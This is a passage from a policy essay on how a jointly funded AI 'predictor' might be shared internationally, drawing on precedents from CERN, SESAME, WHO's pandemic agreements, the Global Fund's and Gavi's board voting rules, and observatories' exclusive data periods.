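It also matters whether an exclusion continues or ends by default. Now that CERN's agreement with Russia has expired, Russia can return only if both sides sign a new one. If a suspension instead expired every year unless the members renewed it, they would have to keep justifying the exclusion. The members should also write down what would end it, such as a withdrawal of troops. They could let the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, decide by vote whether that had happened.

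### Denying help to an aggressor

The case for exclusion is stronger for a predictor than for a particle accelerator. Losing access to the Large Hadron Collider probably made no difference to Russia's army, whereas a predictor could answer questions about explosives or drone batteries. Screening would catch some of these questions, but a government at war could split them into innocent-looking parts for its universities to ask.

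Exclusion also denies an aggressor prestige. ITER received Russia's science minister as an honoured guest in the fifth year of the war, which is hard to defend to Ukrainians. *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, calls Russia's place in the project alarming. Members may also refuse to keep funding a facility that works with the aggressor as before. At ESRF, all the other members condemned the invasion, so ignoring it would have risked far more of the budget than Russia's share.

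But exclusion punishes people who didn't start the war and may oppose it. Almost 200 Russian researchers on CERN's experiments signed an open letter calling for diplomacy and negotiations, according to CERN Courier. A rule that excludes people by employer treats them the same as colleagues who support the invasion. Asking applicants to denounce their government would be worse, because it could put them in danger. Exclusion also ends contact between scientists that might be useful when relations improve, and it gives the state another reason to build its own AI, as China built its own space station after being excluded from the International Space Station.

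Selective enforcement is harder to excuse. In 2022, ESRF stopped inviting Russian organisations to advise it, but ITER, also in France, signed a new agreement with the Kurchatov Institute in 2026. Harici reports that EU countries bought €347.9 million of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025. Governments seem to have excluded Russia mainly where they could manage without it. An operator that excluded Russia for invading Ukraine would also have to explain how it would treat the United States and Israel after their strikes on Iran in February 2026. It might have good reasons for treating the cases differently, but those reasons would be much more believable if it had written its standard before either war.

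Some exceptions would reduce the harm. The EU's regulation allows some services it otherwise bans during public health emergencies. A predictor's operator should make a similar exception for excluded countries, because an outbreak in one of them can spread to all the others.

### Hostile states at SESAME

SESAME, a synchrotron in Jordan that opened in 2017, shows that hostile states can share a laboratory. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Israel and Iran have no diplomatic relations, and Turkey and Cyprus have a long-running dispute over the north of the island (The World, 2018).

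The war of 2026 severely tested SESAME. It began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to The Jordan Times (2026). Within a week, Jordan accused Iran of firing 119 missiles and drones at sites in the kingdom, Dawn reported. Iran and Israel, both SESAME members, were therefore at war, and by Jordan's account Iran was also attacking SESAME's host country. SESAME's council met at ESRF in Grenoble on 19 and 20 May, before the United States and Iran announced a deal to end the war. ESRF (2026) still listed Iran, Israel and Jordan as SESAME members.

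This is good evidence that a shared facility can survive a war between its members, though membership didn't prevent the war. The evidence that their scientists can keep working together is weaker, because ESRF's account omits which delegations came to Grenoble and whether Iranians could still use the machine.

SESAME also has advantages that a predictor would lack. Its members joined knowing they would share it with their enemies, so they had less reason to feel betrayed. Its work is also fairly harmless. When The World visited, an Algerian researcher was using an X-ray beam to test soil from a farming area. A government would worry much more about an enemy with access to a predictor that could help design a missile.

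An operator could copy SESAME on a small scale by reserving perhaps 500 of its 10,000 slots for questions about crops, water, earthquakes and infectious disease. These slots would be open to scientists from every country, including countries the operator otherwise excludes. Reviewers would screen these questions as they do all others, but take extra care with those about disease. Where sanctions forbade the service, the operator would need an exemption from its own government, which would be much easier to get before a war than during one.

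## Sharing benefits with countries that did not pay

Most countries would probably neither help pay for a predictor nor go to war with those that did. Under national shares, their researchers could compete only for the open pool, where they won 800 of the 10,000 slots in the earlier example. They could get more through benefit-sharing, which is a duty to pass part of the gains from a resource or technology to countries that supplied inputs or would otherwise go without.

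In treaties, benefit-sharing is mostly a bargain in which a country supplies something others need and gets a defined return. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed that manufacturers using WHO's flu samples must promise something in return, such as a share of the vaccines they make in a pandemic. WHO also asks flu companies for a combined $28 million a year and has collected most of it.

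### An almost empty fund for nature

The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, applies the same bargain to genetic material from plants, animals and microbes. If a drug company wants to study a Peruvian frog, it needs Peru's permission and a contract setting out what Peru will get, such as royalties or training for local scientists. The company's own government must check that it obtained the material legally, but Peru may have to enforce the contract in a foreign court. Most of these contracts are private, so it is hard to know how much money they have produced.

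Once somebody publishes the frog's DNA sequence, a company can use it without dealing with Peru. In response to this problem, governments agreed in 2024 to create the Cali Fund. It asks companies that use sequence data for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, so nobody has to trace which sequence led to which product. At the revenue rate, a single drug company with $1 billion in annual sales would contribute $1 million. But payment is voluntary, and by October 2026 the fund had collected only $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that an international drug-industry group lobbied to weaken the fund's terms.

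The flu scheme has raised far more, probably because companies need WHO's samples to do their work. They can get a sequence from a public database whether or not they pay.

Governments discussed the fund again at a UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan in October 2026. *‘Where applicable’* (González Senosiain, 2026) reports that one dispute there was over who pays for genetic data that AI uses. The conference president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the suggested rates, set up a working group and ask for views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data. That definition could matter a lot for a predictor trained on millions of sequences, because all of them might slightly affect an answer about an enzyme, and nobody could say which country had supplied the useful one.

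### A fifth of pandemic vaccines

In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that extends the flu bargain to other dangerous pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. If a pandemic began, each participating manufacturer would be bound by a contract to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. Under Article 12 of the agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. Manufacturers would therefore bear most of the cost. The products would go where the need and the risk to public health were greatest.

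None of this is in force. The members left the details to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until the members adopt that annex, under the resolution from WHO (2025). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. In May 2026, the members extended the deadline for the annex to May 2027. Nine rounds of talks had produced no deal by mid-November, although a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

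The main dispute is about when the duties of a pathogen's users begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would impose enforceable duties on users from the moment they get access to a pathogen. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that such contracts could slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to get their samples elsewhere. The African countries also want whoever supplies a pathogen to keep control of the samples and raw data, while the EU would rather connect existing laboratories and databases.

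In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that access to pathogens gives poor countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen from another source. He would enforce the duty to share benefits when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, since governments control that step and don't have to prove whose sample the company used. This seems right, and the Cali Fund's $7,085 supports it.

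### What happened to COVAX

COVAX, an international scheme to buy and share Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion, but many people had caught the virus while they waited.

Rich countries had bought much of the early vaccine supply directly from manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back exports despite COVAX's contract with the institute, and deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November.

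The Pandemic Agreement deals better with the first problem than with the second. If WHO gets its share as products are made, rich countries can't push it to the back of the queue. But the agreement doesn't forbid export bans. Governments only recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary, and they need only "consider" setting aside part of what they buy for other countries. The United States took no part in the agreement, according to SciDev.Net's article *pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*.

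An operator that reserves slots for poor countries should therefore release them every month along with everyone else's, instead of offering whatever remains in December. Protecting those slots from the operator's own government would be harder. If a new disease broke out, the host country might want all 10,000 for its own laboratories, and the American cut-off of June 2026 shows that a government can block foreign users overnight.

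### Paying for what nobody owns

The high-seas treaty, in force since 17 January 2026, covers genetic material from parts of the ocean that belong to no country. Scientists who collect it must announce their expeditions in a shared database and deposit their samples and data where others can use them. Because there is no supplier to pay, developed member countries pay into a common fund. Each initially pays an extra amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's running costs, and the members can later agree on other payments, such as a share of sales. Enforcement depends mostly on reporting. Each batch of samples gets an identifier, and a committee reviews how members share the benefits. The treaty is too new to judge by its results.

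It is a better model for a predictor than Nagoya in one respect. Payments depend on a country's wealth, so nobody has to work out whose data contributed to an answer.

### Answers, models, computing or money

Researchers have begun to apply benefit-sharing to AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025) consider sharing resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and part of the money AI earns. They distinguish three motives for sharing: helping poorer economies develop, letting countries control their own technology, and gaining diplomatic influence. Leading states may also have a commercial motive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Dennis and colleagues for the idea that sharing could appeal to states that want a larger share of the world market.

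The motive affects what a government will want to share. One that hopes to win customers will offer access to its own companies' models, while a country that wants independence will ask for chips or a model it can run itself. For a predictor, the choices differ mainly in how much control the operator keeps:

| What the operator shares | What the country can do with it | Can the operator stop later? |
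|---|---|---|
| Answers | Ask questions that pass the screen | Yes |
| A copy of the model | Ask anything, without screening | No |
| Computing | Run other models or train its own | Yes, if the operator keeps the chips |
| Revenue | Pay for laboratories, staff or anything else | Only future payments |

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two conflict because a copy of the predictor would be the most generous technology transfer, but the operator could not control it, just as with an open model. Sharing answers and revenue is much safer but leaves the recipient dependent on the operator.

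Technology transfer also delayed the Pandemic Agreement. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that it was the last point in dispute, with some countries insisting that it be voluntary and others wanting stronger obligations. The final text calls for transfer "as mutually agreed", which it defines as "willingly undertaken", so no company has to hand over its methods.

If the operator copied the 20% rule, it would reserve 2,000 slots for poor countries, giving away 1,000 and selling 1,000 at the full cost of $1,000 each. The paying states would cover the other $9 million and get 8,000 slots, at $1,125 each instead of $1,000. The scientific loss would also be small. In the earlier example, countries that paid nothing would have won 1,500 slots on merit alone. If all those countries were poor and the other 8,000 slots went to the best remaining requests, the reserve would displace only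 500 of the best 10,000. But the operator should exclude countries that could afford to pay from the reserve, or State C would have a good reason to stop paying.

### What a poor country can offer

The treaties on pathogens and wildlife work as bargains, at least on paper, because poor countries have something that rich countries want. The operator of a predictor might also want something from poor countries, such as data, minerals or cooperation on safety.

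Data is the closest parallel to a virus sample. Nigerian medical records, for instance, could improve a predictor's answers about African patients. But a country has to bargain before it hands the records over for training. It will have more leverage if the operator needs a steady supply, such as monthly reports on drug resistance. Love's objection also applies, since the operator may find similar data elsewhere.

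Minerals are a weaker basis for a claim. Congo and Rwanda mine much of the world's tantalum, which goes into electronic components, but buyers already pay for it. If the price is unfair, or the money never reaches the miners, giving a university free answers is an odd remedy. A government could demand query slots as part of a mining deal, but it might do better to ask for cash.

In return for access, countries could also agree to stop chip smugglers or not to build a dangerous AI of their own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states that aren't at the forefront of AI into an agreement. But this rewards countries for being able to cause problems. India could demand a lot for not building a rival predictor, while Malawi would get almost nothing for the same promise because it can't afford to build one.

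If Malawi supplies nothing in return, it needs a moral argument for sharing the benefits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share the benefits. It contrasts this with the Nagoya Protocol, which it crudely describes as a "payment for genetic resources" deal. The risk is a good reason to give Malawi a say in how safe the predictor must be, but it is less clear why bearing that risk should entitle Malawi to answers about chemistry.

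A more direct argument is that people have a right to science. In *Should we try to patent the sun?*, Hung, Mackenzie and Katrak (2026) cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". People have this right whether or not they have supplied anything. Hung and colleagues would make access the default, with justified exceptions for dangerous technology.

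This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't determine how many slots Malawi should get or who should pay for them. Malawians could benefit from a malaria drug even if a Swiss laboratory had asked all the questions that led to it. A country's claim to slots is strongest when nobody else is likely to ask its questions, as with a crop disease that affects only a few poor countries.

A moral claim also gives Malawi no way to make anyone pay. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes that the UN Secretary-General has reported on "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI skills and capacity, but the Cali Fund shows the risk of relying on voluntary financing. States that accept the moral claim should reserve a fixed share of slots for countries that did not pay, and should do so in the predictor's founding agreement, before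 they know how many slots they will want themselves. Large developing countries could also use Love's approach and let the operator sell in their markets only if it honours the reserve. If they acted together, they could protect countries whose own markets are too small to influence the operator.

### Answers without laboratories

Suppose a chemist in Malawi wins a slot and learns that a compound has a 70% chance of blocking an enzyme in the malaria parasite. She still has to buy or make the compound and test it. If she has no reliable freezer, no supplier who delivers within a month and no money for the experiment, the answer is useful mainly to a better-equipped laboratory elsewhere.

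Many people couldn't submit a question. Hung and colleagues cite estimates that 2.6 billion people were offline in 2023, and that Africa and Latin America have about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity but a third of its people. Researchers don't need their own AI chips to use a predictor that runs on the operator's computers, but they still need an internet connection, and training to ask a good question and spot a bad answer.

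Sharing fewer answers and more money may therefore be better. Suppose poor countries get 1,000 free slots, each answer costs $5,000 to test, and their laboratories have $1 million, enough to test only 200 answers. If the operator instead sold 400 of those slots to companies for $5,000 each and gave the laboratories the $2 million, they would have $3 million, enough to test all 600 remaining answers. This assumes that companies would buy the slots at that price. Some answers, such as a proof or an analysis of existing health records, need no laboratory, so each country should be able to choose how many slots to exchange for money.

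Money alone won't produce trained scientists quickly. Adan and colleagues' framework includes prerequisites for countries' readiness, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need and what stops them from using AI. An operator could start more modestly by paying for a few regional centres, each with a laboratory, a good connection and staff who help visiting researchers write their questions. The centres could also vouch for scientists whose institutions the operator doesn't know.

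## Who sits on the board that allocates

A reserve for poor countries is only as safe as the voting rule for changing it. Four international funds have had to divide votes between donor and recipient governments: the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; Gavi, which pays for vaccines; the Green Climate Fund, which supports climate projects; and the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks.

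### Seats on four boards

The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) give 20 board members a vote. Gavi's board has 18 seats for governments and partner organisations, nine for independent people and one for its chief executive, who doesn't vote. The Green Climate Fund splits its 24 seats equally between developed and developing countries. The Pandemic Fund's board rules are in its *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022).

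| Fund | Donor governments | Recipient governments | Other voting seats |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Global Fund | 8 | 7 | 3 for charities and affected communities, 1 for companies, 1 for foundations |
| Gavi | 5 | 5 | 8 for partners such as UN agencies and vaccine makers, 9 for independent people |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 | 12 | None |
| Pandemic Fund | 9 | 9 | 2 for civil society, 1 for foundations |

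The Pandemic Fund gave donors and recipients equal numbers of board seats after critics complained that donors dominated the board, according to Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right*.

Money still determines which donors get a seat. The Pandemic Fund adds up what governments have contributed and divides by nine. Any government that gave more than that gets its own seat. The fund then repeats the calculation with the remaining money and seats, and the smallest donors share the seats that are left. Nobody can hold two seats, so the United States and the European Commission could each cast only one of the 21 votes, although each had pledged $450 million, almost a third of the first $1.4 billion.

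Seats for recipient countries are usually divided by region. The Green Climate Fund gives three seats each to Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, and Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Gender Climate Tracker's *Launching the Green Climate Fund*. Small island states and the least developed countries get one seat each, and the last seat goes to developing countries outside those groups.

### One vote at the Global Fund

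The Global Fund's board tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, any voting member can call a vote. The board then divides into two groups of ten. The donor group has eight seats for donor governments or groups of governments, one for companies and one for foundations. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries and three for charities and affected communities. To pass, a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each group, or seven votes in each if everyone attends.

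Suppose the board votes on moving $100 million from middle-income countries to the poorest ones:

| Donor group | Implementer group | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 10 for, 0 against | 6 for, 4 against | 16 | Fails |
| 6 for, 4 against | 10 for, 0 against | 16 | Fails |
| 7 for, 3 against | 7 for, 3 against | 14 | Passes |

In the first case, four regions that expect to lose money block the motion. These could be Eastern Europe and Central Asia, Latin America, South East Asia, and the Western Pacific. The Global Fund's *Constituencies* lists seats for all four. In the second case, four donors, such as France, Germany, Japan, and the United Kingdom, block it. A motion with 16 supporters can therefore fail while one with 14 passes.

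If two donors stay away, the remaining eight need six votes, so three opponents can block. Attending and abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

The Pandemic Fund uses nearly the same rule. The Green Climate Fund's rule is stricter. In July 2019, its board decided that a motion needs four-fifths of the votes cast and fails if four members from either side oppose it (Bose, 2019, *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making*). The secretariat of GCERF, a fund for preventing violent extremism, once proposed replacing a two-group rule with a simple majority "for the sake of simplicity" (GCERF, 2015). At the Global Fund, a simple majority would let the donor group's ten members win with one implementer's support.

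The Global Fund can also approve motions without a vote. Four objections from one group normally stop such a motion, but a motion to refuse funding goes through unless four members of each group object. Donors can therefore stop a grant on their own, while recipients need four donors to object with them to stop a refusal.

### A seat, a vote, a veto and influence

A seat on a board lets its holder attend and speak, but not always vote. WHO, for example, has a nonvoting seat on the Global Fund's board. Anyone with enough votes to stop a decision has a veto. Before 2019, every member of the Green Climate Fund's board effectively had a veto, and the United States used its own to block a Chinese loan proposal, according to *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019).

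The new rule removed individual vetoes but didn't make members equally powerful. *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019) reports a complaint from Liberia's representative that the least developed countries would find it four times as hard to block a decision because they have only one seat. Their member needs three allies, whereas the African seats need only one.

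Influence is harder to count. In February 2026, the Global Fund's board set aside $260 million for projects that country grants don't adequately cover. Djoko Kamgain's *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the United States did not support the decision, which passed anyway. One large donor therefore could not veto it, but a donor that loses a vote can still give less next time. The board also labelled some priorities "unfunded", and Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* describes a fund under pressure from shrinking aid and "the weight of the United States".

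### Who speaks, who sets the agenda and where the money goes

Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the board's secretary draws up the agenda with the chair and vice-chair, and any member can ask to add an item. Members should get the papers ten working days before a meeting, which is little time for a delegate who has to consult the dozen governments she represents. A representative who becomes vice-chair stops voting and speaking for her constituency, and her alternate takes over. Helping to draw up the agenda may be worth more to her than the vote.

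Constituencies choose their own delegates. Vaccine makers in developing countries have their executive committee select a chief executive or senior vice-president from one of their companies (DCVMN (2014)). Gavi's governance committee can object if a constituency breaks its own selection rules. Delegates may also report back to those they represent. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) summarizes the July 2026 meeting for groups that hadn't attended, whereas a government delegate might tell only her own ministry.

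Equal seats haven't produced equal participation. Gavi (2017) called strengthening developing countries' role "work in progress", especially on committees. Nine years later, members of its governance committee were still asking how to strengthen these countries' voice and agency (minutes, Gavi 2026). These are Gavi's own records, and they don't include counts of who spoke or whose proposals won. An independent count would take little effort, and a predictor's board should publish one.

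Some evidence suggests that representation changes how a fund spends its money. In 2019, the Green Climate Fund considered a $20 million project for women farmers in Ghana, with $18.5 million of it as a loan. Members from Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and Liberia asked why vulnerable women should have to borrow. Bose reports that the board approved the project while recognising that it could raise the grant portion. At an earlier meeting, members from developed countries had objected to a $9.8 million grant for another project, and the board cut it to $2 million. Both sides could change the terms of a project, but two cases can't show whether equal seats shifted the fund's spending overall. Comparing funds wouldn't show this either, because founders who give recipients more seats may already want to give them more money.

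### Whether being heard makes losing easier

Psychologists have long found that people judge a decision fairer if they could express their views. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which they set students a work target. Students who could comment beforehand judged the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only after the researchers fixed the target still judged it fairer than students who could not comment at all.

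But people can find a procedure fair and still not accept a loss. Peter Esaiasson of the University of Gothenburg and his colleagues later ran a large set of experiments on public decisions and found that a fair procedure helped people accept a decision, but whether they got the result they wanted mattered far more.

Disputes between states are a harder test of voice because a delegate who may feel that the board listened to her still has to defend the result to a minister and a parliament who weren't there. The stakes are much larger than in an experiment with students. After the Green Climate Fund adopted its voting rule, some members from developing countries told Bose that it gave them comfort because the board had addressed their concerns. But they had won real changes to the text, so their comfort could have come from the outcome instead of the hearing. Voice will probably help most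 with small losses, such as getting 1,400 slots instead of 1,500, and is unlikely to satisfy a government that gets none.

### A board for the predictor

Political representatives belong on the board that sets national shares, the reserve for poor countries and the priorities for special calls. These choices divide benefits between countries, and expertise can't determine the right answer. The *GCG Annual Report* (2026) from the Global Center on AI Governance, an African-led research organisation, argues that people with the most technological power shouldn't shape AI's future far from those it affects most. That is a good argument for representing them on this board.

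The scientists who rank proposals shouldn't represent governments. The Global Fund leaves technical review to independent experts, and the Pandemic Fund has a panel of up to 20. The Pandemic Fund seeks a mix of expertise, regions and genders, which helps a panel understand proposals from unfamiliar places without making anyone a national delegate. Both funds' boards still approve individual funding proposals. A predictor's board shouldn't approve individual proposals, because filling 10,000 slots a year that way would be too slow and members would be tempted to trade favours.

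Staff who judge hazards need even more distance from politics, because a delegate who reviewed flagged questions might approve a dangerous one from an ally. But the board should decide how much risk is acceptable for how much scientific benefit, since even countries with no query slots would share that risk. The staff should then apply the board's standard. An auditor could check the staff's work and report directly to the board, as the Global Fund's inspector general does.

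The three states that pay for the predictor in the earlier example also need a voting rule. Suppose their votes match their payments, with 50 for State A, 30 for State B and 20 for State C, and a motion needs two-thirds:

- A and B together have 80 votes, so they can pass a motion.
- A and C have 70, so they can too.
- B and C have 50, so they can't.

State A has a veto. Although State B pays $1 million a year more than State C, the two have equal power, because each can pass a motion only with A and neither can block one alone. If each state had one vote, any two could pass a motion, so B and C could cut A's slots while A paid half the bill.

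It would be better to use one vote each for ordinary business and require all three payers to agree before changing the formula for shares. The Green Climate Fund has a similar protection. Under its 2019 procedures, members can't vote through a policy that would exclude particular developing countries from any type of finance.

Countries that don't pay could form a second group of six seats, including one for the host. Decisions about the reserve, exclusions and the hazard standard would need a two-thirds vote in each group, while the payers alone would set the budget. If three of these seats went to the poorest countries, they could block a cut to their reserve without help from larger developing countries. The payers might resist giving them this power, but without it the payers could abolish the reserve whenever slots became scarce.

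### Delay, blocs, conflicts and departing funders

Boards with many vetoes can be very slow. At one Green Climate Fund meeting, a dispute over choosing a co-chair and consulting developing countries on the agenda took up almost half of the four days, Devex reports. A later strategy took a year to negotiate, according to Changemakr Asia's *After “sleepless nights”, governments strike deal on Green Climate Fund strategy*. Slow negotiations needn't stop a board's daily work, though. At the 2019 meeting where members argued over voting until 3 a.m., they also approved $267 million for ten projects. A predictor's old shares should stay in force until the board agrees on new ones, so that researchers keep getting answers. This favours whoever likes the old shares, so the board should have to review them every three years.

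A double majority may also encourage bloc voting, because it sorts members into two camps before discussion begins. Third World Network reports that in a 2026 dispute over the Green Climate Fund's next round of fundraising, developing-country members stressed rich countries' obligations and resisted adding wider policy questions. But the camps aren't uniform. In the earlier argument about voting, representatives of vulnerable communities sided with rich countries because they wanted money paid out faster, while emerging economies resisted. Separate seats for the poorest countries make such differences visible.

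Conflicts of interest are unavoidable when recipients vote on money they may receive. Companies' conflicts are easier to manage. Vaccine makers gave up their seat on Gavi's executive committee in 2012 but stayed on the full board, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012). A predictor's chip suppliers could similarly advise without voting. Delegates should leave the room when the board discusses an institution they work for, but they can't all leave when it discusses national shares. Requiring support from both groups at least prevents either one from setting its own share without the other's agreement.

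A board's voting rules can't make a funder keep contributing. The United States lost its seat on Gavi's board because it hadn't pledged money for the current period, according to Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* that the Global Fund faced a $5.36 billion funding gap in October 2026. In 2019, rich countries set a voting rule as a condition for new contributions to the Green Climate Fund, even though they already had half the board seats.

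Giving funders control of the board might keep the money coming, but it would give everyone else little reason to trust the predictor. A veto over the budget already protects funders from paying for things they oppose. If a funder stops paying anyway, it should lose its vote, since otherwise it could help decide how to spend other countries' money. It could keep a non-voting seat for two years and regain its vote when it pays again, which would give a new government an easy way back.

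## Who may keep the answers, and for how long

A researcher who wins a query slot will usually want to keep the answer private until she has published. Everyone else, including the applicants behind the 40,000 rejected requests, would rather see it at once. Observatories settle the same conflict with an exclusive period, during which only the successful applicants may use the results. When it ends, anyone can get the data from a public archive.

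### Six months or a year

| Observatory | Usual exclusive period | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 6 months | The largest programmes normally get no exclusive period |
| Webb | 12 months | The largest programmes normally get no exclusive period |
| ALMA | 12 months | Director's discretionary time gets 6 months |
| ESO | 12 months | Raw data from public surveys open immediately |

The clock starts when the data arrive, so a team whose observations are spread over a year has several deadlines.

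Hubble once gave teams a year of exclusive access too. In 2022, the White House told federal agencies to make the research they fund public without delay, and NASA considered opening all of Webb's data immediately. Supporters argued that taxpayers had paid for the telescope and that it won't last forever. Webb also takes most proposals only once a year, so astronomers who have to wait 12 months for another team's data may miss a chance to propose a follow-up. Webb's 12-month period stayed in place after many astronomers objected that large groups with software ready would beat people who teach full-time, have small children or work alone.

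The objection comes down to simple arithmetic. If a small team needs T months to turn data into a paper and a large rival needs t, the small team publishes first when the exclusive period E satisfies

E > T − t

A 12-month period of exclusive access to an answer protects a team that needs 10 months to publish from a rival that needs three. If the period is six months, the rival can publish after nine months, a month before the team.

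After the Webb telescope's first data became public in July 2022, rival astronomers posted papers within days. One candidate galaxy seemed to date from about 250 million years after the Big Bang, but a later spectrum put it at about 1.2 billion years. Haste may not have caused the error, because the galaxy's colours fitted both dates and more months with the same images might not have shown which was right.

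### Genome data within a day

Geneticists went much further than astronomers. In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to release assembled DNA sequences longer than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. This suited a few large centres whose funders were paying them to produce a resource for everybody. But the centres still worried that outsiders would use their data to publish the first analysis of a whole genome. In 2003, funders and scientists meeting in Fort Lauderdale asked users, as a courtesy, to let the producers publish that analysis first, but the data stayed open.

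The economist Heidi Williams studied the effects of the opposite approach. The private company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public project did, and restricted their use for up to about two years, until the public project had sequenced them too. Williams found that these genes later attracted roughly 20–30% less research and product development than comparable genes. Even a short period of control can therefore have lasting effects when many people could build on the information.

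Synchrotrons have a looser rule: users who don't pay for secrecy are supposed to publish. Protein scientists normally put their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, which can withhold an entry until the paper appears, for up to a year. But someone with a dull or negative result may never write the paper. When Patat and his colleagues at ESO surveyed astronomers whose observing programmes had produced no refereed paper, some cited a lack of time or staff. An expiry date works better than a duty to publish because the operator can release an answer without waiting for anyone to write it up.

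### What being scooped costs

The best evidence for eventually releasing data comes from the Hubble Space Telescope. In most years since the mid-2000s, papers based on its archived data have outnumbered those from the teams that proposed the observations. But this doesn't show that shorter exclusive periods would produce more science, because many archival papers use observations that are years old and would have been public under either a six-month or a 12-month rule.

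The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein estimated what a scientist loses when a rival publishes first. They used the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team deposits a structure but can keep it private until later. They found races in which both teams had deposited structures of the same protein before either became public, so the loser couldn't have copied the winner. The losers' papers were about 2.5% less likely to be published and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and received about 20% fewer citations. Structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected much heavier losses. But the comparison leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything, which may have lost the most.

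In their other study, Hill and Stein examined how the fear of losing affects quality. They used what scientists knew before solving each protein structure to predict how important it would be. The more promising structures attracted more competitors, took less time to finish and were of lower quality by the field's standard measures. Rushing is a likelier explanation than important proteins being harder to work on, because the pattern was weaker among research consortia whose scientists had less reason to care about publishing first.

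Together, the two studies support a modest exclusive period. It mainly protects the team's credit, but it also gives the team time to check its work, and science as a whole loses something if the first published version is sloppy.

### When a rival can ask the same question

An exclusive period protects a predictor's answers much less than it protects telescope data. A rival who thinks of the same question can ask the predictor the next day if she has a slot, whereas getting telescope time to repeat an observation takes months, and the observatory can refuse the request.

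The operator could lock each question for six months, but this would cause new problems. A second researcher who was refused would learn that somebody else thought the question worth asking. A laboratory with 20 slots could lock 20 promising drug targets just to keep others away. And the operator would have to decide whether "does this compound block this enzyme?" is the same question as "which of these 500 compounds block it?"

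It would be better to let both teams ask and give each a dated record. The operator could combine the question, the answer and a random string, run them through a function that produces a short code, and publish the code with the date. Nobody can work out the question from the code, and the random string stops rivals from testing guesses. A team can later reveal its question, answer and random string, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. This would prove that the team had the answer by that date, although it wouldn't stop a rival from publishing first.

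The operator could also save computing by giving the second team a stored copy of the answer. If 5% of the 10,000 questions were repeats, that would free 500 slots. The copy would have to arrive as slowly and cost as much as a fresh answer, or the second team could tell that another team had already asked the question.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An operator doesn't have to win a slot, so it can keep its own answers for as long as it likes. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model, which OpenAI had begun training on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A doctoral student could have spent the two weeks between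 the announcement and the release working on a problem that the model had already solved.

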